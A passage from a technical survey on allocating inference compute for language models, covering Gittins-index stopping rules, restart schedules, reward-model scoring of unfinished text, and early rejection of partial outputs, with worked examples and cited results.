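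Weitzman's solution gives each box an index, which is the prize g that someone would have to hold already for opening the box to be exactly break-even:

E[(prize − g), counted as zero if negative] = opening cost.

For the safer box, 0.5 × (14 − g) = 1, so its index g is 12. For the riskier one, 0.2 × (18 − g) = 1, so g is 13. The best policy is to open the unopened box with the highest index, and to stop when the best prize found so far beats every remaining index. Each index depends only on its own box, so the calculation stays manageable however many boxes there are.

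The statistician John Gittins, after whom the index is now named, proved a much more general result, in which each option can take many steps and reveal information along the way. Scully and Terenin describe a box with two stages, where paying a first fee reveals a label and paying a second reveals the prize. An output with one check has the same structure, with the check's result as the label.

Suppose success is worth 1 and each token costs 0.0001. With the check at token 200, finishing a flagged output costs 0.08 for a 10% chance of success, so its index g solves 0.1 × (1 − g) = 0.08, which gives g = 0.2. An unflagged output has an index of 0.89 and a fresh attempt 0.83, so the overseer should finish unflagged outputs and replace flagged ones. With the check at token 800, a flagged output has an index of 0.8 and a fresh attempt 0.75, so finishing the flagged output is better. The restart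 rule gave the same decisions, but here a paused output remains available, so an overseer that runs out of better options can return to it.

The theorem requires the options to be independent and to stay unchanged while the overseer works on something else. Attempts at the same problem are independent only if the overseer already knows how hard the problem is. Otherwise each failure lowers the estimated chance that the remaining attempts will succeed, and the index may no longer give the best order.

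### Forecasting the reward of more thinking

Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *Re-FORC*, apply the index to the hidden reasoning that many models write before they answer. They maximise the reward of the best answer minus λ times the tokens used. If t more tokens lead to a right answer with probability p, the break-even condition is p × (1 − g) = λt, so

g = 1 − λt/p.

The ratio t/p is the number of tokens per success, so this index ranks attempts in the same order as the restart rule. The price λ affects only when to stop altogether. Because p depends on how many more tokens the model gets, the method tries different values of t and uses the one with the lowest t/p. It continues as long as the index exceeds the reward of the best answer so far.

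Zabounidis and colleagues estimated p by training a small add-on that uses the model's internal activations to predict the expected reward after 0, 512, 1,024 and up to 8,192 more tokens. They tested it on three small open Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and averaged the results over four sets of mathematics problems. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the stopping rule used 26% fewer tokens than fixed length limits at the same accuracy, and 21% fewer than DeepConf, which stops when the model's confidence in its recent tokens drops. The rule ends the reasoning and asks for an answer, so some of the reduction may come from cutting reasoning that continued after the model had reached the answer.

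The gains were larger when the system could also choose between starting new attempts and extending old ones. At the largest token budgets, its accuracy was 13.9 percentage points above the best version of DeepConf with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 8.4 points with the 4-billion model and 7.5 points with the 8-billion model. Below about 25,000 tokens per problem, finishing each attempt before deciding whether to start another was more efficient than switching between unfinished attempts, because keeping several open used up the budget.

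The forecasts were sometimes too optimistic, so the system kept sampling when it should have stopped. A rule that always picks the highest index is especially prone to this error because it tends to pick attempts whose chances were overestimated. The rule also assumes that the system can discard a new answer if it is worse than the old one, which again requires recognising success. *OS-Pruner* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, without an explicit forecast, to train a policy that continues only when the expected improvement in the answer justifies generating more tokens.

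### How many outputs to draw

An overseer can use the same equation to decide when to stop drawing finished outputs. If every draw costs c and comes from the same distribution, all the unopened boxes have the same index, and the best policy is to draw until an output's reward exceeds that index. For example, if rewards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and each draw costs 0.01, the index is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. Each draw has a 1% chance of a reward above the index, so the policy takes 100 draws on average.

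The reward distribution for a new prompt is unknown, so the method in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) estimates it from the rewards so far and stops when the best reward exceeds an upper confidence bound on the index. The bound starts high so that a few unlucky draws do not end the search. Reward scales also vary widely between prompts, so the method converts each reward into an estimated chance that a user would accept the output, relative to the top 1% of outputs for that prompt.

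In tests on 200 prompts with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma-2, Llama-3.1, Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 and Qwen-2.5), the method matched the quality of best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer generations. The saving was largest when the quality target was strict. The user set this target directly, so the saving came from adapting to each prompt rather than from weighing reward against cost. In a separate test, cost did set the stopping point. At most cost levels, the method beat best-of-N with the same average number of generations in more than 54% of comparisons. Both results measure quality by a reward model's scores, so an output that scores well only because of the reward model's flaws would count as good.

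### Restarting by the clock

An overseer with no verifier can still restart an output that has run for too long. Computer scientists studied this decision for Las Vegas algorithms, which always return a correct answer but take a random amount of time. If T is the running time and the program restarts after s steps, the average cost of an answer is

E[the smaller of T and s] / P(T ≤ s).

The best fixed cutoff is the s that minimizes this ratio. Scully and Terenin show that the same ratio gives the Gittins index for a job of unknown length in a queue.

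Suppose half of a model's attempts reach the right answer after 1,000 tokens and the other half after 9,000. Without restarts, an answer takes 5,000 tokens on average. Restarting every attempt that is unfinished at 1,000 tokens lowers the average to 2,000. With a cutoff at 900 tokens, no attempt would ever finish.

In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman introduced a restart schedule for when the distribution of T is unknown. It runs the program for 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of time, and so on. Over these fifteen runs it spends 8 units on each of the four run lengths, so it doesn't favor any one cutoff. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) states that if the best strategy for a known distribution takes time L on average, the schedule takes at most a constant times L log L, and no other schedule can improve on this in the worst case. In the example, with a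 unit of 500 tokens, the schedule needs about 3,900 tokens, which is nearly twice as many as the best cutoff needs but still fewer than never restarting.

Unlike a Las Vegas algorithm, a language model can finish with a wrong answer, so these schedules also need a final check. They help when an attempt that has already run for a long time is unlikely to succeed soon. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, found some evidence for this when they sampled 128 responses to each problem from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. Longer responses were correct less often, even among responses to the same problem.

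When many problems share one budget, the overseer can also move on to a different problem. A failed attempt suggests that a problem is hard, so the next tokens may be more useful on another one. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) introduces Reset-and-Discard, which reallocates repeated attempts across problems in this way to solve more of them.

### Continuing or restarting on olympiad problems

Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, had four large commercial models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Muse Spark 1.2) write proofs for 57 olympiad-level problems. Each attempt could run for up to eight blocks of 200,000 tokens. They tested whether, after each block, another block would help more in the same attempt or in a new one.

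A proof can be treated as two tasks, finding the key idea and carrying it out. Suppose a model that hasn't yet found the idea has a 20% chance of finding it in each block. Half the time it also completes the proof in that block, and otherwise it needs one more. A fresh attempt therefore has a 10% chance of succeeding in its first block. Of the attempts that fail in their first block, one in nine has the idea and will finish in the next block, while the rest have the same 10% chance as a fresh attempt. Continuing for one more block therefore succeeds 20% of the time, twice as often as restarting. If the model always completed the proof in the block where it found the idea, an unfinished attempt would contain nothing useful, and the two choices would be equally good.

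To separate the two tasks, the experimenters gave each model a hint of at most 25 words stating the idea of a known proof. With the hint, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs within one block and 168 within eight. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 within one block and 153 within eight, so extra time helped it much more. For each problem, their rule combines these results with the success rates of short attempts without hints and picks the option with the better forecast.

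The table shows average regret, the number of additional proofs lost in the next block compared with the better choice on each problem, out of 171 attempts per model.

| Model | Always continue | Always restart | Predictive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.74 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.14 | 3.62 | 2.29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 1.19 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.14 | 1.38 |
| Average | 4.30 | 2.13 | 1.50 |

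The rule beat both fixed policies on three of the models, but on Muse Spark 1.2 always restarting was better. In a further experiment that suggests why, Hasan and colleagues took Muse's attempts that had failed after three blocks and gave the model the hint either in a fresh attempt or at the end of the failed one. Muse solved 34 of 71 in fresh attempts but only 17 when continuing the failed ones, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 of 48 in each case. The rule assumes that an idea is equally useful whenever the model finds it, which was false for Muse. Muse also ended 38 of its 171 unaided attempts early after finding no gaps in a proof that was wrong, and continuing those attempts can gain nothing.

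The rule's advantage is small. An operator who knew in advance the better fixed policy for each model would have an average regret of 1.79 proofs, only 0.29 more than the rule. The estimates rest on three hinted attempts per problem, and the hints came from known solutions, which an operator wouldn't have for a new problem. The rule also doesn't use the text of an attempt. Its decision is the same for every unfinished attempt at a given problem after a given number of blocks, so a verifier that could distinguish promising attempts from hopeless ones might improve on it. Regret over a single block also leaves out what happens afterwards, the same shortcut that gave the wrong order for Weitzman's boxes.

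### Where to cut back

An overseer can also discard only the end of an output. The restart rule then becomes to resume from the point with the highest V/m, where the options include the prompt and the current end. In the earlier ten-step solution with a slip in step four, suppose each step takes 100 tokens and V is 0.4 at the prompt, 0.5 after step three and 0.2 after step four. Carrying on takes 600/0.2 = 3,000 tokens per success, restarting takes 1,000/0.4 = 2,500, and resampling from the end of step three takes 700/0.5 = 1,400.

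Atri and Luo (2026), in *Expanding LLM Reasoning*, tested how much the position matters by dividing finished solutions into at most twelve segments and resampling from every boundary between them, usually four times. They tested 41 combinations of nine open models, with 8 to 123 billion parameters, and six benchmarks. Resampling from the best positions succeeded 14.8 percentage points more often than resampling from the average position. Much of that difference is luck, because with only four samples per position, an ordinary position often has the highest success rate by chance. In five of the combinations, they chose the best positions using four samples and measured success with four others. The advantage was then 4.25 points, compared with 14.25 when they used the same eight samples for both steps.

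Atri and Luo then trained a program to pick the position from the text, a process reward model's scores and the model's token probabilities. It did better than picking at random, but no better than always resampling from the last one or two boundaries. Resampling from the last boundary takes less computation because the model rewrites only the tail. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MATH-500, this simple rule reached 83% accuracy, 5.2 points more than majority voting with the same number of generated tokens. The result for the only other model they tested this way, Qwen3-32B, was inconclusive.

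This rule can only improve finished outputs, because "last" is known only after a solution ends. The martingale property implies that resampling from a fixed checkpoint under the original settings leaves the average success rate unchanged. An overseer can raise that rate by choosing different positions for different outputs, but this requires a score that predicts which position suits each output. The scores in this experiment added no detectable benefit.

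### Training a model to start again

Instead of leaving the decision to an overseer, Wang and colleagues trained models to make it themselves. Their method, *Re²*, uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high reward. A model continues from a partial solution and either gives an answer or chooses to solve the problem again. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Choosing to start again earns the estimated chance of eventually getting the answer right from scratch,

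p × (1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r),

where p is the chance that an attempt gives a right answer, r is the chance that it ends in another restart, and k is the maximum number of rounds, set at 5. If p is 0.4 and r is 0.3, the reward is 0.57. The model therefore does best to start again whenever its chance of finishing correctly is below 57%.

The models started again in 0.5% of cases before training and in more than 30% afterwards. Wang and colleagues compared the method with DAPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, using the same amount of generated text in training. On five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 2.7 to 5.8 percentage points higher than with DAPO. The gain was largest on problems that the DAPO-trained model solved about half the time, where accuracy rose from 51.2% to 81.7%.

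However, the reward does not account for the number of tokens used. In the example with 1,000-token outputs, a model trained this way would abandon a flagged output at token 800 because its 10% chance of success is lower than the chance from scratch, even though finishing would use fewer tokens per success. The accuracy figures were also measured by letting a model restart until it gave an answer, without counting the extra tokens. Wang and colleagues also compared the two methods using a majority vote over the same number of samples, with every restart counted as a sample. *Re²* was consistently more accurate than DAPO only above 64 samples. With few samples, it could be less accurate on hard problems because too many samples ended in a restart instead of an answer.

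## What reward models say about unfinished text

The restart rule requires V. When sampling continuations takes too much compute, an overseer usually estimates V with a reward model. A reward model returns a number for any text, finished or not. How well that number estimates V depends on how the reward model was trained, and many reward models were trained only on finished texts.

### Four meanings of a prefix score

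In the ten-step solution with a slip in step four, suppose that step five adds no new mistake but builds on the wrong remainder, so V falls to 0.05. A score for this prefix could mean any of these:

| What the score estimates | Training target | Score after step five |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the text so far | Judgements of the prefix as it stands | Fairly high, with a deduction for the slip |
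| Correctness of the last step | A right-or-wrong label for each step | High, because step five adds no mistake |
| Chance of final success | Share of sampled continuations that succeed | 0.05 |
| Rank among rival prefixes | Which of two prefixes led to the better output | Depends on the rivals |

The name "process reward model" covers at least two kinds of model. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes step judges, which check individual steps for errors, from models that estimate whether a prefix can still lead to the right answer. Their scores differ most after an uncorrected mistake. If the mistake is at step four, a step judge may give that step a low score and later steps high ones, so an overseer that uses it should track the lowest score so far. An estimate of success should stay low until the language model corrects the mistake.

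Developers usually produce the targets for success estimates by sampling, say, 16 continuations from each prefix and recording how many reach the right answer. Each target therefore estimates V for the model that wrote the continuations. If an overseer applies the same reward model to a stronger model's text, the scores will probably be too low, because the stronger model recovers from more of its mistakes.

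Scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero. If a reward model added 5 to its score for every answer to one prompt, its comparisons between those answers would not change. So the same cutoff of 2 might reject nearly every answer to one prompt and none to another.

### Why finished outputs do not determine prefix scores

Reward models for chatbots typically learn from pairs of finished answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, the probability that the first answer is better is

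1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. A lead of 2 points means a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the marked preferences.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on finished answers may assign any score to a prefix. They treat the final score as a sum of contributions from individual tokens, and a prefix's score as the sum up to that point. Training fixes only the total for each finished answer. This gives one equation per answer but many unknown contributions, so the system has infinitely many solutions.

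For example, the three parts of an answer with a final score of 4 could contribute 0, 0 and 4, or 10, −9 and 3. Both splits fit the training data equally well, but after the first part, the prefix would score 0 under one and 10 under the other. If each answer's entire score comes from its last token, every unfinished prefix scores 0 and an overseer learns nothing from the scores until the answer is complete.

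The theorem concerns what the training data allow, and a real network may behave much better. Networks tend to give similar scores to similar texts, and a prefix that stops at the end of a sentence can look much like a short finished answer. How well a particular reward model scores prefixes therefore needs to be measured.

Rashid and colleagues ran a small check of this on pairs of human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They cut the summaries at 25%, 50% or 75% of their length, or left them whole, and asked two people which summary in each pair looked more promising. A reward model trained on full texts matched their choices 50%, 43% and 50% of the time at the three cut lengths, and 80% of the time on whole summaries. The pattern fits the theorem, but there were only ten pairs at each length, and fewer after they removed ties. Random guesses would match at least eight of ten choices about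 5% of the time.

### Training on prefixes

The simplest remedy is to include prefixes in the training data. Rashid and colleagues cut both answers in a pair at the same length and label the opening of the better answer "better". Some of these labels look wrong, since a good answer can start badly, but the errors average out with enough data and a flexible enough model. The Bradley-Terry formula applied to two prefix scores then gives the probability that the first prefix belongs to the better finished answer.

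That turns an arbitrary number into an estimate of a final comparison. The estimate still isn't quite V, because the probability is for continuations written by whoever wrote the answers in the dataset, and it compares two prefixes without estimating either one's chance of success.

*From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter requirement called score consistency. If one finished answer scores at least as high as another, then for every t, its first t tokens must score at least as high as the other's. The researchers tested ordinary reward models on pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. Guessing would pick the preferred answer in 50% of pairs. The models scored it higher in 57% of pairs when given only the first 5 tokens of each answer, and in 60% when given the first 50.

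No useful score for unfinished text could be 100% consistent with the scores of finished answers. Suppose opening A can lead to an answer that scores 1 or one that scores 0, and opening B leads to an answer that scores 0.5. To be consistent, A must score at least as high as B when A's answer scores 1, and B must score at least as high as A when A's answer scores 0. Since each opening has only one score, the two scores must be equal, even if A leads to the better answer nine times in ten. Most openings can lead to both better and worse answers than other openings do, so a perfectly consistent score could hardly tell them apart.

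Xie and colleagues train on cut pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, much as Rashid and colleagues do, so the score comes to reflect the more probable order. They noticed that this training can make a reward model worse at judging the text itself. When they used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of human judges, the two models chose the opening of the eventually better answer less than 45% of the time after 5 tokens. A reward model that fits such labels may be learning accidental patterns. Their method therefore discards a cut pair if a reference reward model scores the opening of the worse answer higher, and gives more weight to pairs whose reference scores differ clearly.

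This filter has a drawback for an overseer because the pairs it discards include good answers that started badly, which are the outputs an early check is most likely to reject by mistake.

### Scores that predict their own future

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) trains a reward model so that its score at every token equals the expected final score, given the text so far. The method, temporally coherent reward modeling, adds two penalties to the usual training on pairs of finished responses. One is the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final score, and the other is the squared difference between each score and the next. Both treat the later score as a fixed target, so they move only the earlier score.

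Squared differences are the right penalty here because the mean minimises their average. If a prefix leads to a final score of 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, the guess with the smallest average penalty is 0.2. A score that always equalled the expected value of the next score would be a martingale, like V.

Nikulkov tested the result on pairs of answers cut in half. With Qwen3-32B as the reward model, the share of pairs in which the better answer's first half scored higher rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on finished answers stayed at about 93.5%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 51.1% to 84.7%, but with Qwen3-1.7B it rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%. The test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs. Accuracy might be lower on two attempts by a single model, because their openings tend to be more alike.

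The martingale property held only approximately. Errors shrank as prefixes grew longer, but the scores remained somewhat correlated with their errors, which would not happen if they were true conditional expectations. The expectation is also over continuations like those in the training data. Nikulkov points out that it measures the expected outcome, not the quality of the prefix.

Results on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, show how much these meanings can differ. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with this method on final answers alone reached an average F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) of 44.9, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, trained on step labels, reached 78.3. The second model is nine times as large, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

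### Scores with a stated reliability

Even a score trained to estimate V can be badly wrong on unfamiliar text, and a single number gives no warning. BetaPRM, the method of Li and colleagues, returns an estimated chance of success μ and a second number κ for how far to trust it. Together they define a beta distribution, a bell-like or flat curve over the possible values of V, with standard deviation

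√(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)).

At μ = 0.5, a κ of 2 gives a standard deviation of 0.29, and a κ of 99 gives 0.05.

The training data record how many of 16 continuations succeeded from each prefix. Earlier methods usually trained the score to match the fraction that succeeded, including its noise. BetaPRM is trained to assign high probability to the observed count. Suppose its estimate μ is 0.5. If κ is 2, every count from 0 to 16 has the same probability, 5.9%. If κ is very large, meaning the model is confident, a count of 8 has a probability of 19.6%, about three times as high, but a count of 2 has a probability of only 0.18%, less than a thirtieth as high. The model therefore fits the data best when it is confident only where its estimates are usually accurate.

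A high κ means that the reward model gives a narrow range for the prefix's chance of success, even if the outcome is still uncertain. At μ = 0.5 and κ = 99, that chance is estimated to be close to even, so waiting for more text would help but a better verifier would not. At μ = 0.5 and κ = 2, the chance might be anywhere from near 0 to near 1, so a second estimate or a few sampled continuations could be worth the computation.

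Li and colleagues used the two numbers to allocate computation more selectively on visual mathematics problems. Their system generates solutions in batches and stops when the leading solution's pessimistic score exceeds every rival's optimistic score. Otherwise it picks a promising rival, finds the earliest step with a low pessimistic score, and resamples from just before that step. This used up to 33.57% fewer tokens than finishing 16 solutions every time and gave more accurate answers. Both scores depend on multipliers that the designers choose, so stopping on them does not guarantee an error rate.

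### How closely partial scores track final ones

Published measurements of ordinary reward models on unfinished text seem to contradict one another. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) used a small DeBERTa reward model to score answers by Llama-3.1-8B in blocks of 32 tokens. Over 50 prompts, the correlation between partial and final scores rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.81 after 100 tokens for answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored by the reward model ArmoRM. But *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) called partial scores "usually chaotic". For answers longer than 128 tokens, it found little correlation a third of the way through, even when the prefix ended at a complete unit of meaning.

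Much of the disagreement comes from how much of each answer had been written when its partial score was taken. Quamar and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens, so the third block ended at token 96, three-quarters of the way through the longest answers. For any answer that ended before then, the "partial" score was the final score. Wang and colleagues mention the same effect in their data, where answers shorter than 100 tokens form a straight line because their partial and final scores are identical. An overseer gains nothing from predicting the score of an output that has already ended, so the correlation should exclude such outputs. Qiu and colleagues looked at longer answers at an earlier point.

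The choice of prompts can also raise the correlation between partial and final scores. Wang and colleagues appear to have calculated one correlation across answers to many prompts. Answers to some prompts score high throughout and answers to others score low, which makes partial and final scores agree, but this agreement doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt. If differences between prompts account for three-quarters of the variance in both scores, the overall correlation can be 0.81 even when the correlation among answers to one prompt is only 0.24.

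The studies also used different reward models and compared their early scores with different things. Quamar and colleagues compared a reward model's early scores with its own later scores. They also measured a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.42 after the first block, which means that about 71% of pairs were already in their final order. Xie and colleagues measured agreement with human preferences, which was 57% after 5 tokens. A reward model that misjudges finished answers would score below 100% on that measure even if its scores never changed.

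For the same reason, a high correlation between partial and final scores doesn't show that either one predicts Y. A reward model that overrates confident prose will probably overrate it both after 100 tokens and at the end.

### Dropping the lowest scores in a batch

Scores without a fixed zero can still rank several answers to the same prompt. An overseer can generate a batch, pause partway through and drop the lowest-scoring share. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) introduced Speculative Rejection, which applies this to best-of-N sampling and uses computer memory to determine the checkpoints.

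A graphics processor (GPU) that generates many answers at once must store data for every token of each one. Ordinary best-of-N has to leave room for all N answers to reach full length, so much of the memory is unused at the start. Speculative Rejection begins with far more answers than would fit at full length. When memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the text of each answer so far, and the system drops a fixed share with the lowest scores, such as half. The remaining answers continue until memory fills again, and the system repeats the cut. It returns the finished answer with the highest score.

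Sun and colleagues motivate the method with 1,000 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to a request for help with stealing from a bank account. The answer with the highest final score had a score of 2.92 after 256 tokens and 8.19 at the end. Abandoning every answer that scored below 2.92 at token 256 would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and still returned the same answer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could know this cutoff without first finishing all 1,000 answers. The 85.5% is therefore an upper limit, for one prompt and one checkpoint. Because the cutoff is unknown in practice, the working method abandons a fixed share of the answers instead.

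In the main comparison, Speculative Rejection ran on one GPU, while N in ordinary best-of-N increased until its reward matched. With Llama-3-8B and a reward model based on Mistral-7B, best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 GPUs. Each GPU could finish 120 answers at a time, so best-of-N needed between 1,920 and 3,840 finished answers per prompt. The gain was smaller with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose shorter answers allowed fewer cuts. Better software may also explain some of the difference, because Speculative Rejection ran on a purpose-built system and best-of-N used a standard library function.

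Both methods select for the same reward, so their answers could match in reward and still differ in quality. Sun and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 Turbo compare answers, which came from three models and were this time selected with ArmoRM. Against best-of-120, Speculative Rejection won 66% of comparisons on average, and best-of-3,840 won 63%.

The method can work even when partial scores are fairly weak predictors of final scores, because it only has to keep one excellent answer. Suppose partial and final scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and the overseer abandons the half of 1,000 answers with the lowest partial scores. The best final score will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and an answer that good has a 97% chance of surviving the cut, compared with 61% for an answer that would have ended half a standard deviation above average.

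Relative rejection does not limit the false rejection rate. If 600 of 1,000 answers would end well and the overseer halves the batch three times, only 125 answers remain. The overseer has then rejected at least 475 good answers, so the false rejection rate is at least 79% even with a perfect verifier. If all 1,000 answers were bad, 125 would still remain.

Ranking finished and unfinished answers together may also favour short ones. In the bank-account example, Sun and colleagues followed two answers whose scores both rose between token 256 and the end. An unfinished answer could rank below a finished one merely because its score has not yet risen in this way.

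### Early rejection within a reasoning step

Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025) applied relative rejection to beam search in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*. Beam search keeps several candidate solutions and extends them one step at a time. Usually, a process reward model scores each candidate after a complete step. The search then keeps, for example, the best quarter and samples four versions of the next step from each. With early rejection, the reward model scores each candidate after the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of the step, and the search completes the step only for the best quarter.

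To decide how long to wait, the paper uses a simple model in which every token contributes an independent amount to the score, with the same variance. The score after τ (tau) tokens shares those τ contributions with the score after all L tokens, so the correlation between them is

√(τ/L).

A correlation of 0.8 therefore requires 64% of the length, and 0.9 requires 81%. The same formula applies to accumulating trial data. Verifier scores again may not follow it, because one wrong remainder can undo the effect of a hundred good tokens.

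The paper's measurements follow the formula only loosely. Halfway through a step, partial scores explained 63% of the variance in full-step scores with one reward model and 72% with another, or correlations of 0.79 and 0.85. The formula gives 0.71. In a separate measurement, the correlation was 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. Under the formula, a correlation of 0.78 at token 32 implies a step of about 53 tokens, which would end before token 64.

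Cheshmi and colleagues also state that the risk of losing the best candidate falls exponentially as the partial text gets longer. The bound they prove is

P(the best candidate is dropped) ≤ (N − 1) × e^(−Δ²/(4σ²)),

where N is the number of candidates, Δ (delta) is the smallest expected gap between the partial score of the best candidate and that of any other, and σ (sigma) is the size of the noise. The length τ does not appear. The risk falls with length only if the gap grows relative to the noise. In the simple model it does, because the gap grows in proportion to τ and the noise in proportion to √τ. If the candidates all begin a step by restating the same equation, however, 64 tokens may separate them no better than 32.

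The bound is also weak at realistic gaps. With 64 candidates, it falls below 5% only when the best candidate leads every other by more than 5.3 times the noise (σ), which is 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1 if σ is 0.1. At a lead of twice the noise, the bound is about 23, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The true risk is lower, because the best candidate only needs to be in the top quarter, but the proof does not establish how much lower.

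Both the proof and the correlations concern the score at the end of the current step. The "best" candidate is the one with the highest score at that point, whether or not its final answer is right. A candidate that rechecks an earlier result in step six may look unproductive for 64 tokens and still be the only one to reach the right answer.

The paper reports savings of 1.4 to 9 times the computation without loss of performance, but its detailed results are more mixed. These are the accuracies on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model:

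| Generating model | Candidates | No early rejection | After 32 tokens | After 64 tokens | After 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 46.2% | 39.6% | 42.0% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 51.4% | 47.2% | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4 | 51.7% | 45.9% | 53.9% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64 | 58.8% | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.1% |

Rejecting after 32 tokens made both models less accurate, by about six points with four candidates. Rejecting after 128 tokens barely reduced Llama's accuracy and improved Qwen's. With four candidates, that setting used roughly an eighth of the original computation for either model. With 64 candidates, it used about two-thirds for Llama and just over a third for Qwen. On SAT-MATH, a set of school-level problems, Llama lost accuracy at every setting. With four candidates and rejection after 128 tokens, its accuracy fell from 37.1% to 34.6%.

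Waiting longer before rejecting also reduced total computation, even though it meant generating more tokens for every candidate. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that rejecting later removes more of the bad candidates that would otherwise run long and fail.

### A cutoff on the model's own confidence

DeepConf, one of the methods Zabounidis and colleagues used for comparison, needs no reward model. It measures how strongly the generating model favours a few next tokens over the alternatives and averages this confidence over a sliding window of recent tokens. For each problem, it first finishes a small warm-up batch, typically 16 attempts, and records the lowest average confidence in each. It then sets a cutoff so that a chosen share of these attempts, 10% or 90%, would have stayed above it. It stops any later attempt whose average confidence falls below the cutoff and chooses the answer by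 a vote among those that finish.

Like e-valuator, DeepConf calibrates on the worst value that each attempt reaches. But its warm-up batch contains both good and bad attempts, because nobody has checked their answers. The cutoff therefore controls the share of all attempts that are stopped early. If 60% of attempts are good and the cutoff lets 10% of all attempts finish, the false rejection rate is at least 83%.

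Discarding correct attempts can be acceptable in a vote. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts are right and 40 share the same wrong answer. If only ten attempts finish and nine of them are right, the majority is much clearer than before, even though the cutoff removed 51 right attempts. The cutoff is risky on problems where the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, because it would then remove the low-confidence attempts that had the right answer.

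### Pruning attempts during training

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models also generates several attempts at each problem, and writing them takes much of the training time. Abandoning poor attempts early saves time but changes what the model learns.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, weights each attempt by its reward minus the average reward of its group. (The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation.) Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25, so each success has a weight of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If the trainer abandons eight of the failures and excludes them from the group, four successes and four failures remain. The average rises to 0.5, and the weights become 0.5 and −0.5. Training then reinforces each success less and penalizes each remaining failure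 twice as much.

Perfect pruning would remove the training signal. If the trainer abandoned all twelve failures, each of the four successes would have a reward equal to the group average, and so a weight of zero.

The trainer could instead keep the abandoned attempts in the group and record them as failures. This preserves the average when the verifier is right. When the verifier is wrong, an attempt that would have earned a positive weight gets a negative one, and the model learns to avoid openings that the verifier rejects. A false rejection in training therefore makes similar good outputs rarer in future, whereas one in ordinary use loses a single output.

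Random sampling avoids the bias in the average. The trainer can finish a quarter of the low-scoring attempts, chosen at random, and count each four times. With eight low-scoring attempts that would all fail, the trainer finishes two and counts them as eight, so the average is again 4/16 = 0.25. The average for any one group is noisier, but it is right over many groups. The trainer can also use the finished attempts to measure how often the verifier rejects attempts that would have succeeded.

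### One prefix, three decisions

After the slip in step four, the ten-step solution has V = 0.2 and 600 tokens left. The model's success rate from the prompt is 40%, and a full attempt takes 1,000 tokens. Suppose the overseer has a calibrated score equal to V, and this prefix has the eighth-highest score among ten attempts at the same problem. The odds of a bad ending have risen from 1.5 to 4, so by Bayes' rule the likelihood ratio is about 2.7.

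| Rule | Result for this prefix | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon the lower half of the batch | Eighth of ten | Abandon |
| Finish only if it takes fewer tokens per success than restarting | 3,000 tokens to finish, 2,500 to restart | Restart |
| Reject when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 | 2.7 | Continue |

Suppose a stronger model, with a 90% success rate on this problem, writes a prefix with the same likelihood ratio and the same rank. This prefix has a 77% chance of success. Finishing it takes about 780 tokens per success and restarting takes about 1,110, so the calibrated score now favours finishing. The test still continues, because the likelihood ratio does not depend on the success rate. The ranking rule still abandons the prefix, even though the prefix would probably succeed.

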